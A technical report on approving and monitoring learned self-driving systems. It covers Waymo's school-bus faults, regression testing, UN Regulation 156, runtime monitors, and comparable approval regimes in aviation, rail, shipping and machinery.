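Waymo could have reduced the danger in the meantime. The fault had appeared with one release, so returning to the previous one was an obvious option, although that would also have brought back whatever the new release had corrected. It could also have kept its taxis off the road while school buses were running. Waymo did restrict its service over other faults in 2026. After its software allowed cars to drive into standing water, it tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a remedy, as NHTSA recorded in April. It also changed the scope of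 its operations after finding that cars could enter closed freeway construction zones, a fault that led to a recall of 3,871 systems in June (NHTSA, 2026).

None of the passes caused a collision, so Waymo did not have to report them under the General Order, even though a car that drives past children getting off a bus is more alarming than one towed away with a broken sensor. NHTSA instead learned of the problem from television, and much of the later evidence came from the school district. A sensible reporting threshold would therefore depend on what the vehicle did as well as the resulting damage, and would include passing a stopped school bus whether or not anyone was hurt.

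The most instructive failure was in verifying the fix. Waymo described the defect as a taxi moving off because it had calculated that it was in the way, and corrected that behaviour. The hazard was wider, since a child is in the same danger whatever the reason the taxi moves. A wrong answer from a remote assistant was another way the same hazard could arise, and testing only the corrected software would not have covered it. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause of any of these incidents, and nobody has published how many of the later ones involved remote staff.

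A better check would have counted every encounter with a stopped school bus after 17 November, regardless of what decided the taxi's behaviour. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 encounters without a violation would show with 95% confidence that the taxis pass fewer than 1 in 1,000 stopped buses. If each of the 3,067 vehicles met one stopped bus a week, the fleet would reach 3,000 encounters in about a week of term.

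The company couldn't rely on its own logs alone for this count. In the January case, the log would contain a human's answer that the bus had no active signals, so an automatic search might well have missed the violation. The bus's own cameras showed the stop arms out. Matching those recordings against the taxis' logs would reveal both the violation and the wrong answer that led to it.

Waymo should also measure how often its remote assistants are wrong. Suppose they answer 500 questions a day about school buses and get one in 1,000 wrong. That would be an impressive record for a person, but it would still send a taxi past a stopped bus every two days. The company could measure the error rate by mixing recordings with known answers into the assistants' ordinary work. It could also program the taxi to stay stopped when its cameras detect flashing red lights, even if an assistant answers "No".

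The UN group is beginning to look at this. In an October 2026 paper, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom distinguished remote assistance, in which a person supplies information and the system keeps driving, from remote driving. It also suggested possible requirements for what a vehicle does when expected help doesn't arrive. The Austin case points to a further requirement for what the vehicle does when the help it receives is wrong.

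Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus in Austin that morning had human drivers. Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often people pass school buses illegally before it decided on the recall. Such figures can show how the risk compares with that from human drivers, but the taxi still fails a standard based on a competent and careful driver, because such a driver would have waited.

### Warning signs before a crash

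Crashes and citations are lagging indicators, which count failures after they happen. A leading indicator measures something that tends to come before a crash, so a company can act earlier. Both kinds can serve as the safety performance indicators that UL 4600 calls for.

Two common leading indicators are headway, the distance to the vehicle ahead, and time to collision, the measure used in the cut-in rule. One can indicate danger when the other does not. If two cars travel ten metres apart at 100 km/h, the gap between them is not closing, so the time to collision is infinite. But the car behind covers ten metres in 0.36 seconds, so its driver has almost no time to react if the car in front brakes.

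In the European Commission's test on American driving recordings, the area under the curve was 0.883 for headway and 0.832 for time to collision.

To draw the curve, researchers plot, for every possible alarm threshold, the share of crashes that sets off the alarm against the share of normal driving that does. The area under the curve is 0.5 for an indicator no better than chance and 1 for one that separates crashes from normal driving perfectly. Headway would rank a random crash above a random stretch of normal driving 88% of the time, and time to collision would do so 83% of the time.

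Even with this score, far fewer than 88% of headway alarms may be correct. An indicator with this score might, at one threshold, flag 80% of crashes and 20% of normal stretches. Suppose a fleet drives a million stretches and ten of them end in a crash. The indicator would flag eight of those ten and about 200,000 stretches without a crash, or about 25,000 false alarms for each crash flagged. No engineer could review them all, and a regulator that required a report on each would learn very little.

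The scores may also overstate how well both indicators work as early warnings. In a rear-end crash, the gap between the vehicles shrinks to zero by definition, so part of the separation the scores measure comes from the crash itself unless the measurement ends well before the impact. The Commission plans to extend the analysis to other data, and data from automated fleets would be the most useful addition.

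Leading indicators work better for monitoring a whole fleet than for judging single events. If 2% of stretches of driving normally include a very short gap, about 200 in every 10,000 would include one, give or take 30. A jump to 300 after a software update would stand out within days, long before any change in the crash rate would.

Neither indicator would have exposed the school-bus fault, because the road in front of the taxi was usually clear. To detect that fault, a company needs an indicator taken directly from the claim in its safety case, such as the share of stopped school buses at which the taxi waits until the stop arm folds. NHTSA rejected near-miss reports because of the burden on industry, but companies would need to report only two numbers each month, the school buses met and the school buses passed.

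## Approving learned driving models and their updates

Correcting a fault in vehicles already in service usually requires a software change, which can cause new faults. One Waymo release, for example, led its taxis to pass stopped school buses. The problem is harder with a retrained model, because engineers cannot read the changes as they can with edited code.

### Why retraining differs from editing code

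Suppose engineers want to stop an automated taxi from braking for shadows under bridges. In ordinary code, they could add a rule for dark, flat patches on the road. The rule might be wrong, but they would know which lines they had changed and could list the other parts of the program that use those lines.

A neural network has no separate line for shadows. It stores what it has learned in millions of numbers called weights, and most of them affect its response to many kinds of image. To retrain it, engineers add pictures of shadows on empty roads, and a training program repeatedly adjusts the weights:

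new weight = old weight − learning rate × ∂(error)/∂(weight)

The derivative measures how fast the error on the training examples rises as the weight increases, and the learning rate sets the size of each step. Some of the weights that make the taxi react to a shadow also help it recognise a pedestrian in a dark coat. Retraining can therefore stop the false braking but make the taxi worse at detecting such pedestrians, especially if few of them appear in the training examples. Researchers call a severe loss of earlier abilities catastrophic forgetting.

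An average score can hide this loss. Suppose the old detector missed 200 of 100,000 pedestrians in a test and the retrained one misses 150, a quarter fewer. Among the 1,000 pedestrians who wore dark coats at dusk, however, the number missed rose tenfold, from 2 to 20.

Errors in a planning model can also compound. Guan and colleagues explain that when a learned planner departs from the expert driving in its training data, it may reach situations that are rare in that data, where it is likely to make further errors. Developers can reduce these risks by mixing old examples with the new ones or by keeping part of the network fixed, but they still have to retest the whole model.

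### Frozen models, retrained models and learning on the road

A model frozen at release keeps the same weights in every vehicle until someone installs another version. Type approval can handle such a model because there is only one version to assess. A frozen model can still become less safe as its surroundings change. Its inputs may differ from its training data (distribution shift), as when a new kind of delivery robot appears on the road. The right response to a familiar input may also change (concept drift), as when a new law gives cyclists priority at a junction.

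With periodic retraining, the developer collects recordings from the fleet, trains a new model centrally and freezes it before release. Each car runs a frozen model, even if the company advertises that its cars learn from every mile. Current rules can treat each new model as a software update.

Current approval rules have no workable procedure for a model that keeps changing its own weights in the vehicle. UN Regulation 156, which governs software updates, defines an update as a package that upgrades software to a new version. A taxi that adjusts its own weights receives no package or new version number. After a week, a thousand taxis could be running a thousand different models, none of which anyone has tested. The regulation also requires manufacturers to keep data for detecting changes in approved software, such as a hash, which is a short code calculated from a file's contents that changes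 if the contents do. The taxi's software would stop matching the approved hash after the first adjustment.

Narrow adjustments are easier to approve. If a car only estimates how worn its brakes are and lengthens its following distance within fixed limits, engineers can test the whole range beforehand.

### The update procedure under UN Regulation 156

A manufacturer first needs a certificate for its software update management system, meaning its processes for preparing, checking and delivering updates. According to *Software updates*, a page by the Dutch vehicle authority RDW, either RDW or a technical service audits this system, and the certificate lasts at most three years. The manufacturer can then apply for approval of the vehicle type.

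The regulation identifies approved software by an RXSWIN, where X is the number of a UN regulation. One RXSWIN covers all the software relevant to approval under that regulation, even if it runs on several computers in the car. The original text, published by the UN (2021), requires the manufacturer to keep a register of the software versions and hashes for each RXSWIN, before and after every update.

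The manufacturer assesses an update's effects before releasing it. The table shows how the main questions apply to a retrained pedestrian detector and a retrained end-to-end model.

| Question | Pedestrian detector | End-to-end model |
|---|---|---|
| Which other systems depend on it? | The planner, which engineers tuned to the old detector's confidence scores | Every system that carries out its driving plan |
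| Does the update affect an approved system? | Yes, the automated driving system (ADS) | Yes, the ADS |
| Does it add or alter a function? | Probably not, if the ODD and manoeuvres stay the same | Possibly, because driving habits can change without anyone intending it |
| Do earlier test results still cover the vehicle? | Yes for the brakes, no for detection | Yes for the brakes, hardly any for driving |

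Under UN Regulation 156, the manufacturer must notify the approval authority of any modification that affects the technical performance or documents covered by an approval granted under that regulation. The authority can accept that the vehicle still complies or require a further test report, and it then confirms, extends or refuses the approval. Other UN regulations have similar clauses.

The manufacturer is therefore the first to judge whether an update matters. If it answers the last question in the table honestly, it will have to submit almost every retrained model to the authority, because the old results came from a different model. A manufacturer in a hurry might argue that the function is the same and only the weights have changed.

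Under the original text, the RXSWIN changes only if the update leads to an extended or new approval. Two taxis with the same RXSWIN could be running different models, so an investigator also needs the software version or hash. The regulation also requires that a vehicle be able to restore the previous version, or enter a safe state, if a wireless update fails or is interrupted, but this rollback requirement does not cover a model that installs correctly and then drives badly.

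The UN (2026) notified countries that amendments to the regulation had become binding on 4 June 2026. For vehicles already on the road, GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* describes an interpretation under which each approval that the manufacturer assesses during an update needs its own software identification number (RXSWIN), unless the manufacturer plans no updates for that system. *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations Nos. 13, 13-H, 79, 89, 130* (2026), summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would allow separate approvals for the software in registered and new vehicles. This would help when new taxis get a better camera, because older taxis would still need a driving model trained for the old camera.

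*ADAS L2 developments* (Gouweleeuw and Mostert of RDW, 2026) explains that end-to-end driver assistance may not meet every requirement of the UN rule for such systems, partly because engineers cannot always hold the model to specific limits. Article 39 of the EU's type-approval law allows an exemption if the manufacturer proves at least equivalent safety. After approval, RDW assesses how each software update affects the exemptions. These driver-assistance systems need a supervising driver, but if an ADS needed an exemption, every retraining would also raise the question of how the update affects it.

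### A regression test plan

A regression test checks whether a new version can still do what the old one could. A plan for a detector retrained to ignore shadows might contain these tests.

| Test | Scenes | Condition for release |
|---|---|---|
| The original fault | 3,000 shadows under bridges, with no pedestrian | No hard stop |
| The opposite mistake | 3,000 pedestrians standing in such shadows | No late braking |
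| Earlier faults and safety-case claims | All stored scenes, including crossings, prams and stopped school buses | An engineer has reviewed every new failure and found none dangerous |
| Groups of pedestrians | At least 3,000 each of children, wheelchair users and people in dark clothes | No group is worse off by more than a margin set beforehand |
| Simulated driving | 100,000 miles with road users who react to the taxi | Near misses stay below a limit set beforehand |
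| Fresh scenes | Recordings that the training team has never seen | The same limits as above |

The numbers of scenes come from the 3/n rule, which holds only if the scenes are independent. Testing on 3,000 slightly altered pictures of one bridge would therefore provide far less evidence than testing on 3,000 independent scenes.

Engineers should compare the two versions scene by scene. Suppose the new version passes 24 stored scenes that the old one failed, but fails 6 that the old one passed. The total has improved by 18, but one of the six new failures might involve a child on a crossing.

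A retrained planner needs to be tested in simulated driving. Many developers score planners by how closely the planned path matches a recorded one, but a vehicle can stay close to the recorded path and still hit a cyclist. Guan and colleagues consider this kind of score limited evidence of safe driving.

The fresh scenes prevent developers from gradually fitting the model to the test. They have to be replaced as developers learn from them, so an authority could usefully keep its own set.

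### Stopping a rollout

The company can install the new model in a few taxis first and decide beforehand what will make it end the trial. Crashes that deploy an airbag are too rare to use for this decision, so the company needs a warning sign that occurs more often.

Suppose 50 taxis each drive 200 miles a day, and the old model made two unexplained hard stops per 1,000 miles. The company would expect about 20 stops a day at that rate and could halt the rollout if the daily count reached 34. With an unchanged rate, this would happen by chance on about one day in 370. If the new model doubled the rate, the count would reach 34 on the first day about 85% of the time.

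The engineers retrained the model to make fewer hard stops, but it could do so by missing real pedestrians, which this rule would not detect. The company should therefore also count how often a taxi brakes late for someone on a crossing, and halt the rollout after a single serious event, such as passing a stopped school bus. When the rollout halts, the taxis should automatically return to the previous model, with any restriction on low bridges back in place.

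### A monitor for following distance

A runtime monitor is a separate, simpler component that checks a learned model's output during operation and overrides any output that crosses a limit. If a monitor enforces following distance, the company has to show that the monitor calculates the limit correctly, receives accurate measurements and can brake in time, rather than that the planner never follows too closely in any kind of traffic. Engineers can examine the monitor's short formula much more thoroughly than a neural network, and retraining the planner does not change the formula.

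The best-known formula belongs to Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules that Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, a supplier of driving systems, published in 2017. The minimum gap to the car in front is

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

where vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, and a is the most it might accelerate during that time. The rear car then brakes at b or harder, and the front car brakes at no more than B. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

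The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it starts to brake, assuming it accelerates until then. The third is its braking distance from the higher speed it has reached, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds and the acceleration is 2 m/s². The rear car brakes at 4 m/s² and the front car at 8 m/s².

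d = 10 + 0.25 + 21²/8 − 20²/16 = 10.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 metres

This is about two seconds of driving. The gap depends heavily on the assumed braking. If the rear car could also rely on 8 m/s², the gap would shrink to about 13 metres. A manufacturer can therefore make its taxis seem less cautious by assuming better brakes, so an assessor should check the assumed braking figure against track tests on worn tyres and wet roads.

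Other drivers are also more likely to move into a long gap. If a car cuts in 15 metres ahead, the taxi is too close to it, and the monitor has to brake to restore the gap. If it brakes too sharply, the car behind may hit the taxi.

### What the monitor cannot catch

The monitor can only measure the gap to an object the taxi has detected. Suppose a pedestrian is standing 25 metres ahead, but the perception software reports only a car 80 metres ahead that is also travelling at 20 m/s. The monitor compares 80 metres with the required 40 and lets the taxi drive on towards the pedestrian.

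Measurement errors cause the same problem on a smaller scale. If the front car is actually travelling at 15 m/s, the taxi needs 51 metres, 11 more than the monitor requires. The formula also fails if the front car hits a stationary lorry and stops instantly. Without the front car's 25-metre braking distance, the taxi would have needed a gap of about 65 metres.

Giving the monitor its own radar or lidar helps, but less than it would if the two detectors' misses were independent. If each detector independently misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000, both will miss the same person once in a million encounters. If a tenth of the misses have a cause that affects both detectors, such as a parked van, both will miss the same person about once in 10,000 encounters.

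If an end-to-end model produces no object list, the monitor needs a separate detector. That detector is probably a neural network too, so the company again has to test a learned component, although a narrower one. Guan and colleagues list runtime safety assurance among the open problems of end-to-end driving.

A monitor also enforces only the rules its designers gave it, so one that checks following distance would not make a taxi wait at a stopped school bus.

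### The UN catalogue of AI risks

The UN set up a working group on artificial intelligence in 2025 after Britain and Germany proposed one. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *AI* (2025), approval authorities and technical services lacked a frame of reference for auditing how companies develop learned systems.

The group's catalogue of April 2026 contains 23 risks, including opaque behaviour, poisoned data, distribution shift, insufficient test coverage and concept drift. For each risk, it lists relevant standards and frameworks, such as ISO/PAS 8800. GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes five stages: specifying the use, designing and training the model, managing data, testing, and monitoring in service.

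Later additions deal more directly with updates. The United Kingdom proposed six organisational risks, including ineffective change management and too little independence between the people who develop a model and those who check it (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The draft sent to the World Forum in June had seven risks that affect a system's whole life, including "process drift" (GlobalAutoRegs, *Draft Reference Document for the use of Artificial Intelligence*). Canada also asked the group to include regression and catastrophic forgetting. The industry bodies OICA and CLEPA wanted to merge or delete parts of the text and questioned the need for long descriptions.

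An assessor can use the catalogue as a list of questions to ask about a retrained model. The catalogue sets no limit on how many pedestrians in dark coats the model may miss, and it is not binding. The group did not finish the document in June and now has until June 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The group acknowledged in an earlier draft that existing rules may need review to deal with testing and updating AI.

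### The Dutch proposal to audit the company instead

In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed an AI management system to the same group. It would add an organisational layer to the existing systems for safety, cybersecurity and software updates. An auditor would examine the company's processes instead of each new model. According to GlobalAutoRegs, one aim is to avoid re-approving model updates.

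The main argument for the proposal is the delay caused by having an authority assess every version. Suppose a company retrains its model every two weeks and the authority takes six weeks to assess each version. The company would have three newer versions before it heard back about the first, and its taxis would drive for those six weeks with faults it had already corrected. A few track tests by the authority would probably miss a regression anyway, whereas a good company runs millions of scenes. The proposal would also suit both staged and end-to-end designs.

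RDW has its own reasons to want vehicle approval to change. In its account of a September conference, RDW (2026) wrote that approval traditionally relied on clearly defined approval moments and stable vehicle configurations, while vehicles now change throughout their lives.

The main objection is that a sound process can still produce a bad model. At one release every two weeks, a three-year certificate like the one for software updates would cover 78 models. The authority could check the company at any time, but it might have no reason to look before a crash. The proposal also draws on ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems. Organisations of any size and in any field can use it (ISO, *Information technology*, 2023), so it is too general to set the detection rate a taxi needs.

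Existing certificates have already caused disputes between authorities. Germany reported a case in which one authority had certified a manufacturer's management system and another had approved its vehicle, which made assessment and enforcement difficult. It proposed that a single authority do both. The United Kingdom replied that this would have huge consequences for manufacturers that use several authorities, GlobalAutoRegs reports. In September 2025, several delegations opposed automatic mutual recognition of these certificates, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025). If countries do not trust one another's audits of software updates, they are unlikely to trust audits of AI development, where they have less experience and no agreed criteria.

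The proposal would be safer if it exempted only updates within limits that the authority had approved in advance. The 2024 text of the EU's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems that keep learning, though not for vehicles. Under it, changes that the provider specified at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

For a taxi, the limits could require each update to keep the same sensors, ODD and runtime monitor, pass the regression tests, and roll out in stages with an automatic halt. The tests would include scenes that only the authority holds, and the company would send the authority the results before each release. Any change outside the limits would need an extension of the approval. The authority would receive 26 sets of results a year instead of 26 applications, and could spend its time on the releases in which some group of pedestrians fared worse.

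## How aviation, rail, shipping and machinery approval treat learning systems

The authority that decides whether to approve a self-driving taxi's next driving model has counterparts in aviation, rail, shipping and machinery. Their approval systems were built around conventional software or human crews, and each depends on something that stops working when developers train software instead of writing it. Other parts still work, and makers of learned systems can use them.

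### Aviation: a reason for every line of code

The approval of airliner software rests largely on DO-178C, a 2011 standard that American and European authorities both accept. Developers write down what the software must do, break this into detailed requirements, and link each one to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. They can follow these links in both directions to find missing functions and code that no requirement calls for, which may do something nobody wanted.

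The amount of work depends on how much harm a failure could do. At Level A, where a failure could destroy the aircraft, the tests must exercise every decision in the code and show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Suppose an alarm sounds if the aircraft is below 500 feet and its wheels are up. Three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, one with only the first false, and one with only the second false.

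A neural network passes this kind of coverage test too easily. Suppose a network is meant to find the runway in a camera image. Its program is a short loop that multiplies numbers by weights, adds them up and replaces negative results with zero. The main decision in the loop is whether a number is negative, and a single image will probably exercise both outcomes. Coverage would then be complete even if the network never found a runway. The network's behaviour depends on millions of weights, and engineers can't point to a requirement that makes one of them 0.37 instead of 0.36.

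DO-178C has provisions for data files that configure a program, such as a table of engine limits. A developer could try to treat the weights as this kind of data, but would then have to show that the values are correct. A single weight has no correct value that an engineer could look up, as an engine limit does.

Losing traceability matters because a network's weights can contain the unwanted functions that traceability is supposed to reveal. If every runway in the training images had its approach lights on, the network may have learned to find lights instead of runways. It would then fail at an airfield where the lights are off, and engineers could not trace the failure to a line of code.

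SAE International and EUROCAE, which writes European standards for aviation equipment, formed a joint committee on artificial intelligence in aviation in 2019. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) analyses the gaps in existing standards. The committee has since been drafting a new standard for machine learning, numbered ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. It opened the draft for comment in August 2025, and SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. According to EUROCAE's *WG-114*, a separate analysis of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, isn't due until June 2027. Developers of learned planners may therefore have to wait longer for guidance than developers of detectors.

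### EASA's learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed learning assurance as a substitute for line-by-line traceability, with much of the evidence coming from the data and the training instead of the code. EASA worked out the approach with the Swiss company Daedalean in a 2020 report that used a runway detector as its example.

The developer first defines the ODD of the learned component, such as daylight approaches from up to five kilometres away. The developer then writes requirements for the data and shows that the images cover the whole ODD, that their labels are correct, and that no test image was used in training. After training, engineers measure how well the model works on new images and on slightly disturbed ones, such as images taken through a dirty lens. They then convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer and test it again, because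 the conversion may round the weights and change some results.

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements going down one side and tests coming up the other. Learning assurance adds a second V for data and training, so EASA draws the process as a W.

The process would probably have caught the problem with the approach lights, because someone would have had to check whether the data included runways with the lights off. But it cannot show that a detector meets the very low failure rates expected of aviation's most critical systems. By the 3/n rule, showing that the detector fails on fewer than one image in a billion would take three billion independent images without an error. Designers therefore still need a pilot or another instrument to catch the detector's mistakes.

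In November 2025 EASA turned the approach into a rule proposal, NPA 2025-07, which it presents as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to Aviacionaldia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the proposal covers systems that assist a person (Level 1) or work together with one (Level 2). It leaves out Level 3, EASA's category for more independent automation, so it would not yet help in approving the aviation equivalent of a driverless taxi.

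EASA's 2025 proposal is generic. The agency planned a second proposal for 2026 that would apply it to individual fields of aviation and determine what an aircraft maker or an air traffic control centre has to do. The EU also widened the legal basis in July 2026. The amending regulation on EUR-Lex adds a paragraph to seven articles of the main aviation law, requiring the Commission to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes rules on AI safety components. Aircraft makers, like carmakers, therefore meet those requirements through their own industry's law.

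### Proving what a collision-avoidance network does

A test checks one input at a time, but for some small networks, engineers can prove a statement about every input in a range.

Suppose a tiny network sets a vehicle's speed s, in metres per second, from the distance d to an obstacle, in metres:

h₁ = max(0, d − 2)

h₂ = max(0, d − 6)

s = h₁ − h₂

Engineers want to prove that the speed never exceeds 3 m/s when the obstacle is within 5 metres. At these distances d − 6 is negative, so h₂ is zero. If d is below 2, h₁ is zero as well and the vehicle stands still. Otherwise the speed is d − 2, which is at most 3. These two cases cover every distance from 0 to 5 metres, including those nobody tested.

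Larger networks work the same way. Each unit is either at zero or switched on, and once a program fixes which units are on, the network becomes a set of linear equations. A network with 300 units has 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is too many to check one by one, so the program has to rule them out in large groups.

The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or no turn, according to a table of scores for different distances, angles and speeds. The table takes up more than two gigabytes, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to imitate it in less than three megabytes. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues proved, for instance, that one of these networks always advises a strong right turn when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left, within stated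 ranges of distance, angle and speed.

The program also found a fault that ordinary testing could easily have missed. If the two aircraft are far apart in height and the last advice was a weak left turn, the network should either repeat that advice or cancel it, but in one case a network did neither.

A designer can also keep the original table as a backup. In 2021, Mathieu Damour and colleagues proposed that the aircraft use the small networks where engineers have proved the networks' advice acceptable, and parts of the table elsewhere.

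This works because the inputs are a few physical quantities, so engineers can write "the other aircraft is near" as a range of distances. No one knows how to define "a person is crouching beside a trailer" in pixel values. The researchers could also check the network's answers against the table, and no such table exists for street scenes. Formal proof is therefore promising for a small learned controller that receives distances and speeds, but much less so for the camera system that measures them. If the camera system reports the wrong distance, the vehicle could hit someone even though the proof about the controller is still valid.

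### Rail: an independent assessor and three ways to accept a risk

EU railways manage changes under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013). The company proposing a change first judges whether it is significant, considering how new and complex it is, what would happen if it failed, and how easily the company could monitor and reverse it. For a significant change, the company identifies the hazards and shows that each risk is acceptable. The regulation, as reproduced by Lexaris, lists three ways to do this. All three are harder to apply to a learned system, such as a camera system that detects obstacles on the track.

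| Way to accept a risk | Usual method | Problem for a learned obstacle detector |
|---|---|---|
| Code of practice | Follow recognised written rules that control the hazard | Railways have no long-established rules for training a detector |
| Reference system | Compare with a similar system that has a good safety record | An earlier version may look similar but make different mistakes |
| Explicit risk estimation | Estimate how often the hazard will occur and how much harm it will do | Tests can show a low miss rate, but not an extremely low one |

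EU rules set a design target of no more than one failure in a billion operating hours for a technical failure that could lead directly to a catastrophic accident. By the 3/n rule, a thousand trains running day and night would need about 340 years without such a failure to demonstrate that they meet the target. Driverless metros mostly avoid the problem, because fences and platform doors keep people off the track and conventional signalling keeps the trains apart.

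Rail's independent assessment is more useful to other industries. An accredited or officially recognised body examines how the company applied the process and writes a safety assessment report. The company then signs its own declaration that it has controlled the risks, so it cannot pass responsibility to the assessor. Another assessor cannot reopen the report for the same system if the company shows that the conditions of use are the same. EU rail law thus settles when to accept another body's audit, a question that vehicle authorities still dispute.

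The rail rules also address the buildup of small changes, a problem that retraining makes worse. When a company judges whether a change is significant, it should count all the safety-related changes to the same part of the system since the last full assessment. Updates that each look minor can therefore together require an assessor.

### Shipping: the IMO code of May 2026

Ship approval relies on both detailed technical rules and a qualified crew. The flag state enforces the technical rules through surveys and certificates. The international collision rules require a proper lookout by sight and hearing, and refer to good seamanship. A program that keeps the lookout takes over work from the crew that the ship's certificates never covered, much as self-driving software does in a car.

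The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted a code for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships in May 2026. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) describes the code as goal-based, aiming for the level of safety expected of a conventional ship. The NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* analyses a draft that covers both remotely operated and autonomous ships, even those with a crew on board. The drafts also require an operational envelope, similar to an ODD, and a plan for what the ship does if it can't stay within that envelope.

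The code took effect on 1 July 2026. According to Sea and Job's *IMO adopts first global code for autonomous ships*, it covers large cargo ships in international trade, and countries will not have to apply it for at least two years. IMO then intends to make it binding through SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea. IMO's 2025 timetable had a binding code entering into force in 2032.

The standard "expected of a conventional ship" is as hard to measure as "a competent and careful human driver". An owner has to find out how well human crews keep a lookout, and in which waters, before claiming that a program does as well.

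The IMO's safety code for autonomous ships relies heavily on people to catch mistakes. According to PortCalls' *IMO adopts safety code for autonomous ships as AI tech advances* (2026), the master keeps overall responsibility, even when not on board. The people in charge must also be able to understand what the system reports, verify its decisions and override it, according to Shipping Telegraph's *IMO adopts first ever global code for autonomous ships* (2026).

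At sea, a person can often verify each decision before the ship acts on it. Two ships six nautical miles apart, heading towards each other at 20 knots each, meet in nine minutes, which gives a remote officer time to check the radar and reject a bad turn. A taxi travelling at 50 km/h covers the 12 metres to a pedestrian in less than a second. An approval argument that depends on a person verifying each decision therefore cannot be applied to road vehicles without changes.

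### Machinery: when a manufacturer needs outside approval

The EU's rules for machinery cover most warehouse robots and driverless forklifts. Manufacturers usually approve their own machines by assessing the risks, designing the machine to meet a list of safety requirements, signing a declaration and attaching the CE mark. An outside examiner, called a notified body, takes part only for certain categories of product.

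From 20 January 2027, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) replaces the present machinery directive and extends compulsory outside assessment to systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions. A safety function protects people, and its failure could increase the risk to them. For example, a network performs a safety function if it stops a forklift for a pedestrian, but not if it only picks the shortest route.

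The rule covers safety components sold separately and systems built into a machine. For a built-in system, the notified body examines only that system. The manufacturer can submit a specimen for examination, have each machine examined, or have the notified body approve and monitor its whole quality system. The last option resembles the Dutch proposal to audit how carmakers develop AI.

The regulation does not define "self-evolving", and it is unclear whether the term includes a model frozen at release. Intertek (2025), a certification company, thinks it does, because the model evolved during training and shows the results in operation. Intertek would gain business from this reading, but the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023) gives it some support, since it justifies outside assessment partly by the systems' dependence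 on data and their opacity, which a frozen network shares. However, the preamble also excludes "software incapable of learning or evolving", which may cover a frozen network because it no longer learns.

The Commission is writing a non-binding guide to the regulation. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reported in November 2026 that the Commission's chapters on AI safety functions and autonomous machines were unfinished.

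The answer may not matter much for a separately sold person detector. All protective devices that detect people are on another list, which lets manufacturers assess their own products only if they follow European standards covering every relevant requirement. The European Commission said that manufacturers cannot avoid outside assessment when those standards are late, according to the minutes in *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025). The answer matters more for a truck maker that builds a frozen detector into its own machine, because that list covers the device and not the truck.

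Notified bodies also have little experience to draw on. At the same meeting, in April 2025, a representative of the European standards organisations said that few machines seemed to use AI-based safety systems.

### Logs, limits and the 2026 amendment

The Machinery Regulation is more specific about records than the other regimes.

| Record | Which machines | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of safety software uploaded after sale, and data on interventions | All machines with such software | Five years after the upload |
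| Data on safety-related decisions by software-based safety systems | Machines with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy | One year after collection |

National authorities can request both records, but only to check that the machine complies with the safety requirements. An injured warehouse worker would need another legal route to see the records. The regulation does not specify which decision data the machine must keep, so one manufacturer might store every detected object and another only the stop commands.

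It is stricter about learning in use. The manufacturer must set the limits of each safety function beforehand, and neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard. A machine that learns must also stay within its defined task and movement space. A forklift could therefore learn to turn more smoothly, but not to pass people more closely if that might endanger them.

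The rules on modifications are weaker. A "substantial modification" requires a new conformity assessment, but the term covers only changes that the manufacturer did not plan and that call for certain extra protective measures. Planned monthly retraining would not count, even if the new model missed more people. The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover planned updates, and a manufacturer with a type-examination certificate must tell the notified body about changes that may affect compliance. There is a strong case for reporting a retrained detector, but the manufacturer first judges whether it has to, as it does under the road rules for updates.

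The EU's July 2026 amendment also stopped most of the AI Act's duties from applying directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's rules, such as those on data quality, human oversight, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents.

This should simplify approval. Ireland asked in 2025 whether a manufacturer might need one notified body for the machine and another for its AI. But for up to eighteen months after January 2027, notified bodies will have to assess learned safety functions without those detailed requirements. The AI Act's own duties for AI in products start on the same date in August 2028, so they would not have filled the gap.

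### The standard for driverless forklifts

ISO 3691-4 is the international safety standard for driverless industrial trucks. It covers braking, speed, warning signals, the detection of people and the layout of the areas where the trucks work. It doesn't apply in areas open to people who are unaware of the hazards.

ISO 3691-4 is voluntary. A manufacturer that follows a European standard can presume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers, but only once the Commission has cited that standard for the new regulation. At the April 2025 meeting, the standards organisations reported that copyright problems were holding up citations of European standards based on ISO texts. A manufacturer should therefore check the current list of cited standards before relying on ISO 3691-4.

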